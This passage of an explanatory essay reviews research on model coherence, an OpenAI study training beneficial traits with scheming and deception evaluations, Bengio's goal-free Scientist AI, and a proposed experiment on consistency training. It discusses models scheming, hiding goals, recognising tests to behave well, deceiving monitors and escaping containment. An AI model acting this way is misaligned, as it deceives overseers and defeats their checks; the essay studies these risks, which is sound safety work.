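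Even if larger models really are less willing, these data can't show that coherence is the cause, because knowledge and many other things also increase with size. And since the study is about preferences, it gives no direct reason to expect that training a model's credences to be consistent would change its preferences.

### Coherent behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues' survey asks for a one-letter answer. On longer tasks, models look much less coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and measured whether they failed in the same way each time. They split the error into two parts:

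error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its average answer is right and all its errors are random.

The table applies this to a model's credence in the right answer, using squared gaps and just two attempts for simplicity.

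| Credences on two attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 50% |

The model in the last row is more accurate than the one in the first row and its answers vary less, yet it counts as more incoherent because its bias has fallen even faster than that variation. So a rise in incoherence doesn't mean a model has become more erratic.

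Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions, but the pattern also held across attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

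As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though these results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they could pursue it consistently.

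When the researchers averaged several answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the first row of the table, averaging four answers would cut variance to 0.0225 and incoherence to 12%. An AI that acts in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

None of this measures probabilistic consistency. A model that gives A a credence of 0.6 and not-A a credence of 0.5 on every attempt violates the axioms, but its incoherence is zero because its answers never vary. The model in the first row of the table could obey the axioms on both attempts while giving the wrong answers a total credence of 0.1 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The study does show that stated credences also vary between attempts. When told to give a probability for each option, the commercial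 models showed the same pattern as when they simply chose an answer.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is plausible for honest mistakes on hard tasks, but their results are weaker evidence about scheming, because measuring bias requires a known right answer. A schemer that answers exam questions correctly to seem trustworthy shows no bias on them, however steadily it pursues its own goals elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that their method limits what they can say about hidden objectives. They also expect bias to dominate when developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, because a more capable model would reach that goal more reliably.

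Steadier behaviour would help both aligned and misaligned models complete long plans, whether those plans are safety experiments or escapes. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step plan on 36% of attempts. At 99.8% per step, it completes 90%. If today's models lack steadiness more than good aims, making them steadier would make them more useful, but it would also remove an obstacle for any model with bad aims.

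### Training beneficial traits

The studies of preferences and behaviour mostly compare existing models, so they can't serve as co-movement tests. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, comes closest to one. It uses realistic conversations written to bring out 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, across 12 areas, including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user says she can't find a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier, and a good response withdraws the claim without inventing another source.

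The researchers trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the standard data with the new conversations and rewarded the traits. This second copy did better on 44 of 53 evaluations (83%) built independently by others, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

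A control experiment suggests that rewarding the traits caused the improvement. Rewarding them improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, but when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten improved significantly. A model that practised the traits only in medical conversations also did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside medicine. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

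Part of the improvement on deception came with more refusals. The next table compares the standard copy with the copy trained on all 15 traits. The last column covers only questions that both copies answered, and higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | Refusals | Score when neither refused |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | 0.549 → 0.551 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | 0.613 → 0.610 |
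| Deception on tasks with images | 8.3% → 15.9% | 0.617 → 0.629 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% → 30.6% | 0.050 → 0.122 |
| Truthfulness (a trained trait) | 2.1% → 3.2% | 0.377 → 0.544 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that refusals don't explain the overall gains, since scores still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations when counting only questions that neither copy refused. But three of the four results on scheming and deception barely changed. Leaving out refusals may remove cases where training helped, because a model that refuses a task instead of deceiving someone has improved. Still, the 83% figure overstates the evidence for greater honesty.

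At least two of the 15 traits were epistemic. Truthfulness meant making the strongest claim the evidence supports without downplaying uncertainty, and metacognitive transparency meant showing assumptions, uncertainty and corrections so that a person could inspect them. Scores on held-out conversations rose from 0.371 to 0.542 for truthfulness and from 0.323 to 0.467 for transparency. But the researchers graded written responses against criteria, and didn't score numerical credences for accuracy or check them against the probability axioms. They also trained all the traits together, so the epistemic ones may have caused most of the reduction in deception or none of it.

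In a comparison of 13 OpenAI models, scores for metacognitive transparency had a correlation of 0.93 with scores on a test of factual accuracy. This shows that transparent models tend to make fewer false claims, but not that they scheme less.

The study mostly measured models' propensity to misbehave, not their ability to deceive. This gap matters because the copy trained on the traits also became more capable, scoring 76.2% on difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for the standard copy, and 30.5% on realistic programming tasks, compared with 23.4%. One result bears on concealment. The researchers had another model look for misbehaviour in the written reasoning, and scored it by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it correctly cleared. This score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming evaluation, so the training seems to have made misbehaviour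 easier to spot there.

The trained copy could also have scored better because it recognised tests and behaved well in them. Of the 53 evaluations, 16 used data from real users to reduce this problem. The trained copy did better on 14 of those, but by only 3.6 points on average. That is encouraging, but the smaller gain means some of the improvement may have been specific to artificial tests.

### A predictor without goals

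If danger comes from combining good credences with bad preferences, one solution is to build a system that has only the credences. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a credence. An inference system then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

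P(answer given data) = sum over theories of P(theory given data) × P(answer given theory)

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether releasing an engineered microbe would cause serious harm. The system gives 0.6 credence to a theory that implies a 10% chance of harm and 0.4 to one that implies a 50% chance. It should answer 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. If it relied only on the likelier theory, it would answer 10% and might approve a release it should have blocked.

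Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they can learn to imitate people who have goals or tell lies. Scientist AI would treat what people write as something to explain. If a tobacco company wrote that smoking was harmless, the system could attribute the statement to the company's interest in selling cigarettes, without treating it as true. Bengio and colleagues hope to use such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail on other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

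This is the most direct attempt to use consistent, calibrated credences to improve safety. Calibration is essential because a guardrail that estimates a 1% risk when the real risk is 20% would let disasters through. The 2025 paper argues for the design in principle but doesn't demonstrate it in a finished system.

One objection is that someone else can supply the goal the predictor lacks. A short program could list a thousand possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some aim, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. Together, the program and the predictor form an agent. This agent becomes more effective as the predictor's credences improve, whether the person using it is planning a coup or designing a vaccine.

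The design would still remove the danger of a scheming model, whose goal is hidden in billions of numbers that nobody can read. The program's goal is written in its code or in the user's request, where an overseer can look for it. The predictor could also serve as a guardrail by checking the program's actions, but only if whoever runs the program wants them checked. So a predictor without goals seems to help much more against scheming than against deliberate misuse.

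Training could also introduce a goal by accident. Suppose a predictor publishes forecasts of whether there will be a run on a bank. A forecast of 99% frightens depositors and makes a run 99% likely, while a forecast of 5% keeps them calm and makes a run 5% likely. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the first and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the second. A predictor trained on the results of its own published forecasts would therefore learn to cause bank runs. Its developers could avoid this by scoring it only on outcomes that its forecasts couldn't have influenced.

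### The missing experiment

Damani and colleagues rewarded calibrated confidence, Dragonevskiy penalised contradictions, and Qiu and colleagues taught models to update their beliefs, but none of them measured deception before and after training. OpenAI measured deception but trained many traits together. The test that WX Blog proposed therefore still has to be done by training one reasoning quality at a time.

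The OpenAI study is a good template. Researchers would train four copies of a model equally, but for three of them they would replace 5% of the standard data with sets of logically related questions that have known answers.

| Copy | Data in the replaced 5% | Reward on that data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard data | Standard |
| Answers | Related questions | Right answers |
| Calibration | The same questions | The RLCR reward, for right answers and calibrated confidence |
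| Consistency | The same questions | As for calibration, minus a penalty for contradictions between answers |

Comparing the consistency copy with the calibration copy would isolate the effect of penalising contradictions, and comparing the calibration copy with the answers copy would isolate the effect of rewarding calibration. The consistency copy also needs the accuracy reward, because Dragonevskiy's models sometimes collapsed without an accuracy reward. Results vary by chance between training runs, so the researchers would need several runs of each kind.

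Researchers should run this experiment twice, starting once from an ordinary model and once from a version deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. Without the second version, the experiment might show only that well-behaved models remain well behaved. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, so a reassuring result from this version would be weaker evidence than a worrying one.

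After training, the researchers would measure:

- consistency and calibration on new subjects, using checks that the training didn't target and credences inferred from decisions as well as stated ones
- general capability
- propensity to deceive, with refusals counted separately
- ability to deceive a monitor
- how well the model distinguishes tests from real conversations, scored on a labelled mixture of both
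- how well it does safety work, such as finding flaws in a plan for containing another AI

Researchers could also repeat Mazeika and colleagues' survey and Hägele and colleagues' measurements. If training a model to have more consistent credences also made its preferences more coherent, that would support the worry that better reasoning gives a muddled model definite goals. If its preferences stayed the same, there would be more reason to treat consistent credences as a separate quality from coherent preferences.

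Deception may be rare, so the experiment needs many trials. The researchers would need to give each copy of the model about 3,800 opportunities to deceive to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the deception rate from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. The model also has to be capable enough to deceive a monitor at least occasionally. The models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in existing training studies are cheap to train but may be too weak, so an AI company is best placed to run the full version.

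A rise in successful deception wouldn't show that consistency training is more dangerous than ordinary training, which may raise deception more. The researchers should therefore include a standard copy that they keep training until it does safety work as well as the consistency copy. Suppose the original model deceives successfully three times per 1,000 opportunities, the consistency copy four times and the extended standard copy six times. Consistency training would then have produced the same improvement in safety work with a third of the added deception. If the consistency copy instead deceived successfully seven times, ordinary training would have been the better choice.
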